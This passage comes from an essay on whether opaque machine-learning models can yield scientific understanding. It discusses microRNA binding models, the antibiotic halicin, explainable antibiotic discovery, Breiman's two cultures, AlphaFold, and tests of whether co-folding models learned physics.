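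Hegarty also changed the simulation to clear each part from memory once that part was no longer needed. It could then finish the pulley problem with only 3 units. This works because each part of a pulley system directly affects only the parts next to it. In a cell, a protein at the end of a pathway often affects one at the beginning, so a biologist can't always forget the earlier steps. Whether people can divide a mechanism into modules therefore depends on how its parts are connected as well as how many there are.

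Software can sometimes divide a complex system into parts that a person can follow. *PARADIGM-SHIFT predicts the function of mutations in multiple cancers* describes an extension of PARADIGM that examines one gene at a time. It estimates the gene's activity once from the molecules that regulate it and again from the molecules it affects, then compares the two estimates. If the gene seems much less active than expected from its regulators, a mutation may have disabled it. A biologist can understand this comparison and test it in cells while the computer keeps track of everything else.

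Ratti and López-Rubio accept that simulations help but argue that no human could anticipate how changing one step of a very large model would affect all the others. That is probably true, but few experiments require anyone to anticipate every effect. A biologist who blocks the modification enzyme wants to know what happens to the cell's own DNA, not to every molecule in the cell. Software helps less when biologists don't yet know which parts belong together, because they don't know which comparison to ask for.

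### Machine learning as part of an explanation

In *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology*, the philosopher Fridolin Gross argues that molecular biologists often combine learned models with mechanistic ones, and objects that philosophers often imagine scientists choosing between the two. His main example is a 2019 study of microRNAs by McGeary and colleagues in David Bartel's group at MIT.

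MicroRNAs are RNA molecules about 22 letters long that reduce gene activity. A microRNA can attach to a matching stretch of messenger RNA, the copy of a gene from which the cell makes a protein, and cause the cell to break down that messenger RNA sooner. The strength of the attachment depends on more than the matching letters, and simple chemical rules predict it poorly.

McGeary's team measured in test tubes how strongly six microRNAs bind to 262,144 short RNA sequences. They also added microRNAs to human cells and measured how the levels of messenger RNA changed. They then trained two connected models on both sets of data:

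- **A neural network** predicts how strongly a microRNA binds to a short sequence.
- **A biochemical model** adds up the binding at all the sites on a messenger RNA and predicts how much its level will fall. Its equations describe microRNAs attaching, detaching and speeding up the messenger's breakdown.

Training adjusted both models together to reduce errors in predicted binding and predicted messenger levels. The team then tested the combined model on microRNAs that weren't in the training data, in a different type of human cell. The model did 50 per cent better than the best earlier method.

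The network doesn't explain why a microRNA binds to one sequence more strongly than to another. Gross replies that every mechanistic explanation stops somewhere. Biologists don't explain gene regulation in terms of particle physics, and most who study it don't need to know how each letter contributes to binding. They would accept the same explanation if the binding strengths came from an experiment, although the measurements wouldn't explain the binding either. Gross sees AlphaFold similarly, because biologists seldom want a protein's structure for its own sake but can use it to explain what the protein does.

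This case shows that biologists can use a model to guide a build-it test even if they can't follow all of it. Ratti and López-Rubio treat these two abilities as one. Nobody can work through the network in their head, but biologists can use the combined model to predict which messenger RNAs will decrease, then add the microRNA and check.

The case doesn't show that biologists can do without intelligible models altogether. The biochemical model provides most of the explanation, and its parts have clear meanings and its main consequences are easy to see. For example, more binding sites generally mean less messenger RNA. Ratti and López-Rubio could accept this and still insist that an explanation needs a part that people can follow, but they would have to give up the broader conclusion that large learned models can't contribute to explanations.

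Gross acknowledges that one example can't show how a whole field will develop, and gives a reason to expect similar successes mainly where the range of cases is limited. The number of possible pairs of microRNA and target sequence is very large but finite, whereas the climate can always move outside the range of past observations. One climate model that used a neural network to represent clouds failed at temperatures outside its training data. Cells are somewhere in between, since a disease or a drug can create conditions that no training set covers.

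### Explaining a tumour and classifying it

Ratti returned to the subject in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), arguing that opacity is a problem for some scientific goals but not others. The chapter responds to Humphreys, who thinks machine learning may push people out of the centre of science. Ratti says scientists have "epistemic control" over a method to the extent that it meets two conditions. *Tracking* means that the method responds to the standards of the field and that scientists can establish that it does. *Tracing* means that at least some scientists can explain in the field's terms how the method reached its result. A laboratory technique for copying DNA, for example, meets both conditions if each step follows current standards and a biologist can say how the final product came about.

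To explain a cancer mechanistically, biologists would have to match the parts of a learned model to molecules, and the relations between those parts to how the molecules affect one another. Ratti considers this impossible for the large models used in cancer genomics. But researchers also want to sort tumours into types, partly to tailor treatment, and for this they don't need to know how the model formed its groups. They can compare the groups with clinical and laboratory measurements to see whether the groups are stable and medically meaningful.

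Ratti adds that people control much of what surrounds an opaque model. For instance, they choose the data and decide which errors matter most. A cancer test that misses fewer tumours usually raises more false alarms, and someone has to decide how to balance the two.

The contrast between explaining and classifying seems too sharp, though. Ratti's own example of a loss of control is a network that classifies medical images as cancer or not cancer using non-medical information accidentally included in them. That is a failure of classification, and opacity makes it harder to notice. Comparing the results with clinical records will reveal the error only if the records come from somewhere without the same accidental clue. Scientists can therefore classify tumours with an opaque model, but they need more independent evidence than if they could see what the model was using.

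The chapter also argues that tools influence what scientists try to do. Because learned models are good at prediction and classification, biologists who use them may gradually spend less effort on mechanisms without deciding that mechanisms matter less. Ratti says this is already well under way in biology and cites the study of The Cancer Genome Atlas. But the papers in that study come from a single project, and the microRNA study shows that biologists can also use learned models to investigate mechanisms. A better test would follow many laboratories over time and record whether they run fewer build-it tests after they adopt machine learning.

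## The view that opaque models can give insight if the evidence is good

Some philosophers accept that nobody can fully follow a deep network but think scientists can still learn with it. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that an opaque model can itself help explain a phenomenon if enough evidence connects the two. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that scientists can get a hypothesis from an opaque model and then justify it by other means. One could accept Duede's argument and reject Sullivan's, because a model can lead people to an explanation without being part of it.

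### Link uncertainty

Sullivan begins with a model that is easy to follow. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether neighbourhoods could become racially segregated through individual preferences alone. He laid out two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other type. After many moves, the two types ended up in separate areas.

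Schelling's model shows one way in which segregation could happen. It doesn't show that any real city became segregated this way, since racist institutions might have been the whole cause. Sullivan calls this problem *link uncertainty*, meaning a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. Twenty years after Schelling published the model, a geographer's tests gave limited evidence that the preferences in it affect where people live. The tests didn't make the model any easier to follow, but they meant it could help to explain real segregation.

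So people can follow a model completely and still not learn why something happens, but Sullivan also needs to show that they can learn from a model without following it completely. Suppose a climate model computes factorials, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can do this in several ways, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one it uses. But Sullivan thinks people could explain very little with a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. On this view, deep networks are less opaque than that, because their builders know how they trained and tested them and can check roughly which parts of an image affect a prediction.

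The philosophers Räz and Beisbart object to the comparison with factorials. Someone who doesn't know how a program computes factorials can still say what a factorial is, but nobody can say in the same way what function a trained network computes. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images, far too many for anyone to list the network's output for each. Schelling also chose the rule for moving coins, whereas a network's rules come from its training. Sullivan acknowledges in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a later reply to other critics, that machine-learning models are "data-driven instead of theory- or hypothesis-driven".

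### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan's main evidence is a comparison of three deep networks that are about equally hard to follow. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and they use this knowledge to decide whether to take a biopsy. Sullivan argues that the same knowledge provides the link between the network and the disease. A doctor can use the network to help explain to a patient why a mole needs a biopsy, and researchers can investigate any new visual patterns it picks up. The developers trained it mainly on white skin, so it is unreliable on other skin tones.

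The evidence is weaker for Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It predicted 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models, but did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. The researchers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often people are tested doesn't show who has it. If so, the network was relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, not only on signs of disease. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient can suggest correlations to investigate but can't yet explain why a patient becomes ill.

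The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. When it compared five photographs of a gay person with five of a straight person, it told them apart 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb affect both orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and how people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan therefore argues that the model, however accurate, gives no understanding of why people differ in orientation.

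The comparison gives good reason to think that evidence matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't, because all three networks are equally opaque. To show that, someone would have to compare models with equally good evidence but different degrees of opacity.

The mole network may also add nothing to the explanation, since dermatologists knew which features of a mole suggest cancer before anyone trained it. Sullivan replies that a model remains useful after researchers have established the link. Schelling's board, for example, still shows why people with certain preferences are likely to end up living apart. That is a good reply for Schelling's model, because anyone can see how the preferences produce the pattern. It is less convincing for the mole network, because nobody can see how it gets from the picture to the diagnosis.

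### Using a model only to find a hypothesis

Philosophers have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which a scientist comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which scientists assess the reasons for accepting it. According to Duede, opacity is a problem mainly when people treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, because they can't examine the reasons behind it. How the network produced the output doesn't matter if scientists only use it to decide where to look.

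Duede gives one example from mathematics and one from geophysics. Mathematicians who study knots suspected that a knot's geometric measurements were related to its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from the measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They then wrote down a conjecture using the three measurements that contributed most to the network's success. The conjecture had exceptions, so they revised it and proved the new version without reference to the network. It limits how far the signature can differ from a quantity calculated from those three measurements.

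In the other example, a network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85, against 0.58 for the best existing theory and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three, none of them used in the theory, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists can judge a theory that includes these quantities by how well it fits physics and new earthquakes.

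These cases support Duede's claim about justification. But in both, the researchers needed to know which quantities the predictions depended on or resembled, as well as the predictions themselves. Duede answers that the mathematicians could have found this out without looking inside the network, by trying different combinations of inputs. Trying combinations is practical with a short list of measurements, but not with a million letters of DNA.

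### Opaque models of the brain

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, apply a similar argument to neuroscience. They respond to the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who thinks that models of the nervous system can be intelligible or accurate but not both, and that neuroscientists who choose accuracy therefore give up understanding. Crook and Kästner agree that more accurate models are often harder to follow, but they deny that scientists who use them must understand the brain less, because understanding a model is different from understanding what it represents.

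Crook and Kästner imagine a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding two numbers, which he can do perfectly in his head. Alice's model has five weighted numbers. She sometimes mixes up the weights and makes arithmetic mistakes, and she always leaves out the fifth number, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the behaviour better, even though Bob understands his own model better than she understands hers.

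The example shows that a half-understood model can be more useful than a fully understood one. But Alice's numbers correspond to the real factors, and she can work with most of them herself. People who use a deep network often have neither advantage. Crook and Kästner accept that researchers have to interpret such a network and combine the results with other evidence.

A study by Kozachkov and colleagues shows how a model can give insight even when much of the network remains opaque. They trained networks to remember items over a short delay. Only some of the networks had connections that changed briefly with use, as the connections between real neurons do. Both kinds coped with distractions, but when the researchers removed connections, the networks with changeable connections got worse more gradually. Their activity was also more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex, an area involved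 in memory. The researchers could learn from the comparison because they had built in the difference themselves. The results make it more plausible that brief changes in connections support short-term memory in real brains, but confirming this would take experiments on animals.

Similar performance is not enough to show that a network and a brain work in the same way. People recognise objects mainly by shape, but Crook and Kästner note that networks trained to recognise images tend to rely on texture.

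### Halicin

Antibiotic research is a useful test of these arguments because chemists can check a prediction by testing the molecule on bacteria. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for molecules that kill bacteria by training a deep network to predict whether a molecule would stop the gut bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The training set contained 2,335 molecules, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*, and 120 of them were active, according to *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design*.

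The network treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. It gives each bond a list of numbers and repeatedly updates the list using those of neighbouring bonds, so that each list reflects more of the surrounding structure. It then combines the lists into one for the whole molecule and uses it to calculate a score. The score estimates how likely the molecule is to stop bacterial growth and comes with no explanation.

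The team applied the network to a library of 6,111 compounds that included existing and experimental drugs. One promising candidate, which the team renamed halicin, blocks a human enzyme and has a very different structure from known antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics*, a review from February 2026, notes that favouring unfamiliar structures made the team more likely to find a drug that worked in a new way. In mice, halicin successfully treated infections with *Clostridioides difficile* and with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists all standard antibiotics.

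Stokes and colleagues also searched more than 107 million molecules from an online database. They tested 23 of the network's suggestions and found that eight, or about 35 per cent, killed or inhibited bacteria, compared with about 5 per cent of the molecules in the training set. The comparison is rough because the two collections contain different kinds of molecules, but it suggests that the network saved the team a lot of work.

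Researchers learned how halicin kills bacteria from experiments on the compound, not from the network. Bacteria maintain a difference in acidity across their membranes and use it to produce energy. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* explains that halicin removes this difference.

This is what Duede describes. The network suggested halicin, and ordinary laboratory work showed that it was an antibiotic and why. The case gives less support to Sullivan's view, because the tests are strong evidence that the network can find antibiotics, but nobody can use the network to explain why halicin is one.

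### Finding the substructures behind the predictions

A later project also tried to find chemical reasons for the predictions. Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, point out that black-box models usually give no chemical insight. They suspected that their networks had picked up on particular substructures (groups of connected atoms within a molecule) and that these could be used to predict whole classes of antibiotics.

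Wong and colleagues trained networks to predict both antibiotic activity and harm to human cells, and applied them to more than 12 million compounds. For compounds that scored well on both, an algorithm searched for a *rationale*, a substructure that accounted for the high score. Compounds that share a rationale form a possible structural class. The researchers then tested 283 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections. The classes based on rationales contained a disproportionate share of the compounds that worked.

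One class of compounds worked against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many antibiotics, and against enterococci that resist the antibiotic vancomycin. Bacteria developed little resistance to it, and it reduced MRSA infections in the skin and thighs of mice. Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023) describes it as active against Gram-positive bacteria, which have thick cell walls.

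The new class seems to kill bacteria in much the same way as halicin, by disrupting the membrane gradient they use to make energy. The Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* contrasts the two by saying halicin is specific to Gram-negative bacteria, which have thin walls. That can't be entirely right, since halicin also treated mice infected with *C. difficile*, which is Gram-positive.

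The halicin network gave chemists a list of promising molecules. The rationales also gave them the general hypothesis that molecules with a certain substructure tend to kill *S. aureus* without harming human cells. A chemist can apply this hypothesis to an unscored molecule, or use it to plan a new one, without running the network. The hypothesis is therefore closer to what de Regt means by intelligibility. It also makes the network easier to check, because a chemist might recognise a substructure that is likely to be toxic or belongs to a familiar antibiotic.

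However, the rationales didn't reveal the mechanism, because knowing which atoms matter doesn't explain what they do to a membrane. The high success rate within the predicted classes is good evidence that the rationales were informative, but a substructure could be common among active molecules without causing the activity. One could test this by making a version of the molecule with only the substructure changed and checking whether the new molecule still kills bacteria.

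The two studies also do not show that explanations help researchers find more drugs, because Wong and colleagues used different bacteria and data, and screened for toxicity as well. A fair comparison would give two teams the same network and experimental budget, but show the rationales to only one.

In a project published in October 2025, researchers used deep learning to design new molecules from scratch instead of searching existing collections. They made 24 of them, and seven killed bacteria selectively. Two of the seven, which worked in different ways, reduced infections in mice, one of gonorrhoea and the other of MRSA. Molecules with similar structures were also active, which is some evidence that the researchers had found classes of antibiotics and not just two isolated molecules.

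*A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*, published in October 2026, uses explainable models to choose which natural products to study as possible antibiotics. According to the paper, traditional computational methods often fail on new kinds of structure, and natural products are complex and seldom appear in the usual screening collections. A model's past accuracy is the weakest guide to its predictions about unfamiliar molecules, which are the predictions researchers most want.

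### Why explain a model that already works

Boge argues in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that the reason for explaining a successful model depends on what the model is used for. In medicine, the purpose may be to persuade patients to accept a reliable treatment. At one conference, the audience had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15 per cent risk of killing the patient and a robot surgeon with a 2 per cent risk, whose workings nobody could explain. All but one person chose the human. In science, Boge thinks, the ultimate purpose is to understand the phenomenon, and explaining the model is only a step towards this.

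Boge describes three ways to get from a model to such understanding. Scientists can work out how the model computes its answers and use the same method themselves. They can find out which variables it relies on and build a separate, explanatory model that makes the same predictions. Or they can study the predictions without explaining the model, as Sullivan would allow. Boge thinks this last approach is worthwhile but usually gives a much weaker kind of understanding.

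The antibiotic studies fit this quite well. Chemists learned from the halicin network's predictions alone that certain molecules were worth testing. The rationales also gave them an idea of what those molecules had in common.

### Whether good evidence requires looking inside

Sullivan treats opacity and link uncertainty as separate problems, but Räz and Beisbart, whom Boge follows here, argue that they are not. A network may predict well by using features that merely correlate with the real causes. It could then fail on new cases, and it wouldn't explain even the cases it got right. To rule this out, scientists have to know which features the network uses and how it combines them, and knowing this means understanding the network at least in part.

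Sullivan's own examples support the objection. Researchers doubted the link in Deep Patient because they suspected that it was using the frequency of tests, and doubted it in the orientation network because it was using grooming. Both doubts are about how the network works. Sullivan also mentions a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and recommends catching such errors with maps of the important parts of an image, which are a simple form of post-hoc interpretation.

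Beisbart adds in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that scientists usually can't tell whether a network contains an explanation. Suppose a network trained on weather records correctly predicts a thunderstorm. A scientist can say that the network turns the morning's measurements into a forecast, but this doesn't identify a law, a cause or a mechanism. A conventional weather simulation is different, because its programmers put the equations of fluid flow into it.

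Researchers do sometimes find an explanation inside a model. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built two of Newton's other laws into the network, so Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

A defender of Sullivan can reply that understanding comes in degrees and that rough knowledge of a network is often enough. Räz and Beisbart agree that people can use an opaque network to learn how things in some area are related, such as which symptoms tend to occur together, but deny that this amounts to knowing why something happens. If both sides accept that much, they disagree mainly about how much a scientist must know about the network before using it in an explanation.

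Another reply is that scientists can often test the link without looking inside the model, for instance by trying a diagnostic network at a different hospital. But as with Ratti's cancer images, such a test exposes a misleading clue only if the new data lack it. Knowing what the network uses lets scientists choose the right test instead of guessing.

With antibiotics, the outside test is much more direct. If chemists change a substructure and the molecule stops killing bacteria, they have evidence about the molecule that doesn't depend on how the network works. But the explanation then no longer involves the network, so the reply defends Duede's position better than Sullivan's.

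The microRNA study that Gross describes is a better example for Sullivan, because the network remains part of the explanation. Biologists can check the network without looking inside it, by measuring binding strengths in a test tube. Doctors cannot check Deep Patient this way, because nothing it computes between the medical record and the diagnosis can be measured separately.

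## The view that prediction comes first and human understanding is optional

Sullivan and Duede both treat an opaque model as a means to human understanding. Others think that scientists with accurate predictions already have most of what they need, and that insisting on understanding can hold research back.

### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman made the classic case for this view in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Breiman pictured nature as a black box, where variables x go in and results y come out. Statisticians in the data-modelling culture assume a form for what happens inside the box, for example

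y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise

Statisticians in the data-modeling culture estimate a model's coefficients from data and use them to draw conclusions about nature. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the process that produces an outcome y from inputs x as unknown. They look for any function of x that predicts y well and judge it by its accuracy on new data.

Breiman's main complaint was that the data modellers' conclusions were about their model, and applied to nature only if the model resembled it. For example, the straight line fitted to the activator formula was easy to interpret but wrong. Breiman thought that poor predictions were the best warning of such a mistake, and that many statisticians never checked how well their models predicted.

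Breiman also pointed out that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Two regressions might use different sets of five variables and have almost the same error, yet lead readers to different conclusions about which variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses describe the same event differently.

Breiman still wanted information about nature, and thought that an accurate complex model was a more reliable source of it than an inaccurate simple one. This position is milder than saying that understanding doesn't matter. The Rashomon effect is also a problem for the algorithmic culture, because if many models predict equally well, accuracy can't show which of them correctly describes the process that produced the data.

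### Predictive biology

*The new era of predictive biology* (Kimmel, 2026) proposes a field whose core task is prediction. Systems biologists try to map the interactions among a cell's molecules and hope that understanding will follow. Kimmel thinks this has failed for all but the simplest interactions, since few equations predict development, immunity or drug responses at all well. Predictive biologists are willing to skip the mapping and train models on past experiments to predict the results of future ones. In their view, "predicting the future state of a system is understanding".

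Kimmel's best argument concerns the number of possible experiments. A stretch of 100 DNA letters has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible versions. A biologist who wants the version that most increases a gene's expression would usually start from a sequence that works and try variants of it, but the best sequence may look nothing like the known ones. A predictive biologist would instead measure thousands of random sequences, train a model on the results, and use it to search much more widely. Kimmel cites ESM3, a protein model that produced a working fluorescent protein very different from any known protein.

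This argument is convincing for design, because an engineer who wants a strong sequence can measure whether the model's suggestion works and doesn't need to know why. It is less convincing as a claim that prediction *is* understanding.

Kimmel says that predictive biologists care more about mutual information than about direct causes. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

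I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Suppose two genes are both on in the same half of all cells and both off in the rest. The mutual information sum has two non-zero terms, each equal to ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½, so it comes to 1 bit, the maximum for two on-off variables. Swapping the two genes gives the same value, so it can't show whether the first gene switches on the second, the second switches on the first, or something else controls both.

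Biologists who put prediction first still need to know about causes, because they want to know what happens when they activate or repress a gene. This requires the right kind of data, so they can train models on the results of perturbations, which are deliberate changes to cells such as switching off a gene. A model that correctly predicts the results of new perturbations has captured something about cause and effect, even if nobody can follow how it works.

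### Computational irreducibility

Some processes may have no short description for anyone to understand. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to know its outcome is to simulate it step by step. Much of physics consists of ways to avoid such simulation. For example, a physicist can calculate how far a stone falls in t seconds as ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, without simulating every moment of the fall.

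Simple rules don't guarantee a shortcut for predicting what a system will do. In the Game of Life, a mathematical system invented by John Conway, each square of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Yet mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

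Lawrence and colleagues suggest that irreducibility may explain why reasoning from general laws works less well in biology than in physics. They distinguish it from emergence, which depends on the observer. A property stops being emergent once someone learns to predict it from the parts, but no discovery would provide a shortcut through an irreducible process. If cells are irreducible, biologists who want a short theory of them won't find one. Winsberg similarly argues in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* that scientific progress no longer requires simple theories, and gives AlphaFold as an example.

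However, a model that predicts an outcome without simulating the process is a shortcut. Lawrence and colleagues accept that the success of structure prediction shows that protein folding is reducible "to some extent". AlphaFold is therefore poor evidence that biology has no shortcuts. At most, it suggests that some shortcuts are too long for people to follow. That limit depends on human memory and present methods of analysis, and better methods could change it.

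### How AlphaFold2 predicts a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In the early 1960s, experimenters found that many proteins could refold into their original shape after being unfolded, which means that the sequence of amino acids usually determines the shape. Before deep learning, researchers predicted shapes either by calculating which arrangement had the lowest energy or by copying the known structures of related proteins. As Lawrence and colleagues describe it, AlphaFold2 draws on both traditions:

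1. **Relatives.** The system starts with the protein's sequence and lines it up with similar sequences from other organisms. Suppose that amino acid 20 is positively charged and amino acid 90 negatively charged in one species, and that the charges are the other way round in another. Positions that change together like this often touch in the folded protein, because a change in only one of them would break the contact.
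2. **Pairs.** A network called the Evoformer turns the alignment into lists of numbers for each position and each pair of positions. It updates each pair using other pairs that share a member with it. The reason is geometric: if A is 5 units from B, and B is 4 units from C, then A and C can be at most 9 units apart. The network doesn't have to obey this rule, but its design makes such relations easier to learn.
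3. **Shape.** A second network, the structure module, treats each amino acid as a separate object with a position and an orientation, and works out where they all go. Turning the whole protein round makes no difference to the calculation, just as it makes no difference to a real protein's shape.
4. **Confidence.** The system also estimates how likely each part of the predicted structure is to be right.

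AlphaFold2 far outperformed its competitors in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have already determined but not yet released.

AlphaFold2 is only a partial example of prediction without understanding. Its designers knew that related proteins have similar shapes and that distances must be geometrically consistent, and they built the system around these facts. Lawrence and colleagues describe such choices as a transfer of human understanding to the machine. People understood a good deal about the problem before training began, even if they can't follow what the network learned.

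### Predicting a structure and explaining folding

Folding is the process by which a protein chain reaches its final shape, or structure. AlphaFold2 predicts the structure without simulating folding. A correct structure doesn't show which parts of the protein came together first, how long folding took, or why some copies folded incorrectly.

Lawrence and colleagues nevertheless call AlphaFold2 a "better-reduced" description of folding than our best physical theories. Classical mechanics can describe folding with a few terms, but the calculation is enormous. When they wrote their paper, it was still infeasible to simulate the physics of proteins with more than about 50 amino acids. AlphaFold2 takes weeks to train, but it then predicts a structure in seconds or minutes, with far fewer calculations than a simulation.

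The comparison is not quite fair, because a simulation produces the folding pathway as well as the final structure. It also starts from one sequence and the laws of physics, whereas AlphaFold2 uses related sequences. AlphaFold2 is better described as a reduced account of which shapes natural proteins have.

"Reduced" can also mean either short to write down or fast to apply. The laws of mechanics are short to write down but slow to apply to a protein, while AlphaFold2 is fast to run but has a huge number of parameters. Someone who knows the physics can make rough predictions without a computer, for example that the oily parts of a chain will tend to end up inside the protein, away from water. Nobody can do this with AlphaFold2's parameters, so mechanics is more intelligible by de Regt's standard, even though it is slower to apply.

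Lawrence and colleagues have some evidence that AlphaFold2 learned more than its training task. It predicted new versions of a repeating shape called a beta solenoid, which were not in the experimental structures. These versions look chemically plausible, but experiments have covered too little of this family to settle whether they are real. AlphaFold2's confidence scores are also about as good as the best specialised method at identifying disordered regions, the parts of a protein with no fixed shape, although nobody trained it to do this. Both results suggest that the system learned some general relations between sequence and structure, but they do not establish whether those relations are the physical ones.

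### Whether AlphaFold solved the folding problem

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised AlphaFold's developers for solving the 50-year-old problem of predicting proteins' structures. Scientific American also judges that AlphaFold largely met the benchmark its developer, DeepMind, chose for it. But if the problem is to explain how a protein's sequence determines its shape, no human has solved it yet.

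Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks what follows if AlphaFold did solve the problem. Three claims all seem reasonable but can't all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are also scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, which would mean that no human has it or any way of getting it.

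Predictions need a known principle behind them because a good record isn't enough. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because a theory predicts it. But if a guru with a good record predicted future Nobel-winning discoveries, nobody would count those predictions as scientific knowledge.

Zakharova keeps this requirement but drops the idea that knowledge must be accessible to humans. On this account, AlphaFold contains a principle of folding that science knows, although no individual scientist does. Zakharova draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who treats science as a social system that can know things its members don't. For Bird, such knowledge must be something that can be stated as a claim, comes from a process that filters out errors, and is used in further research. AlphaFold's structures fit this description quite well, since researchers check the system's accuracy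 and use its predictions to look for drugs.

The solution assumes that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding, which Zakharova accepts without defending. AlphaFold may instead use shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold, a possibility Zakharova leaves for separate investigation. If it uses such shortcuts, its untested predictions would not meet the paper's own requirement for knowledge.

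It seems easier to give up the requirement that models be interpretable. Scientists accept readings from an instrument if they know how often it is wrong, and they could treat AlphaFold the same way. Zakharova objects that a known error rate establishes only reliability, and that knowing the odds of a lottery isn't enough to know that a particular ticket will lose. But experimentally determined protein structures are sometimes wrong too, as Zakharova acknowledges, and biologists still count them as knowledge.

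Even if Zakharova is right, the result is knowledge without insight, because a biologist can't explain why a mutation makes a protein misfold using a principle that no human can access.

### Whether the models learned physics

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold3 predict how a protein and a small molecule, or ligand, fit together. When the binding site is not given, AlphaFold3 places about 81 per cent of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom), compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method. When the site is given, it places over 93 per cent correctly, compared with about 60 per cent for a traditional physics-based program.

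Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, report these figures and then ask whether the models respond to changes as physics requires. They started with the protein CDK2 and its ligand ATP, which carries a negative charge. They changed all the amino acids that touch ATP, in three ways:

- **Removal.** They replaced each one with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which took away most of what held ATP in place, including several positive charges.
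- **Packing.** They replaced each one with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket and push ATP out.
- **Inversion.** They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different properties.

After the removal, all four models still placed ATP in the same position. After the packing, two of them left it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on another protein, MEK1, with a ligand that was not paired with it in that data. Three of the four models placed the ligand correctly in the normal protein, and those three kept it in nearly the same position after every change.

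Masters and colleagues then applied the changes to 285 protein-ligand pairs and tested AlphaFold3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, it placed 78 per cent of ligands correctly in the unaltered proteins, and still put between 42 and 52 per cent in the original position after the changes. Users therefore can't infer from a high confidence score that a prediction accounts for the chemistry.

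The test is limited because Masters and colleagues didn't make the altered proteins and relied on chemical reasoning to decide that the ligand should leave. Another limit is that the models have to place the ligand somewhere, even if it wouldn't bind at all, but this can't explain why a model would place it in a pocket full of bulky amino acids or with overlapping atoms. The models did respond to some changes. When the team added methyl groups to a sugar ligand, which weakened its attraction to the protein, one model moved the sugar out of its pocket at the first addition, and AlphaFold3 moved it out gradually.

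*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* also finds that the models' accuracy correlates strongly with a test case's similarity to the training data. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) takes the binding-site tests to mean that current models mostly interpolate between known examples, and cautions designers against relying on the models for physics.

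A newer study, Hasyim's *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026), tests the physics without altering the binding sites. Real proteins move between several shapes, and physics determines how often each one occurs. Hasyim measured how often the co-folding model Boltz-2 generates each shape. Some shapes are so rare that ordinary sampling would almost never find them, so Hasyim steered the model towards them and then corrected the frequencies for the steering.

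In experiments, a tiny designed protein called chignolin is outside its folded state about 45 per cent of the time, but only 0.0025 per cent of the structures Boltz-2 produces for it are unfolded. Boltz-2 also produced only the inactive form of the enzyme Src, which has a well-known active form too. A user who saw only the most likely structure would get a good picture of folded chignolin but would not learn that the protein spends nearly half its time in other shapes.

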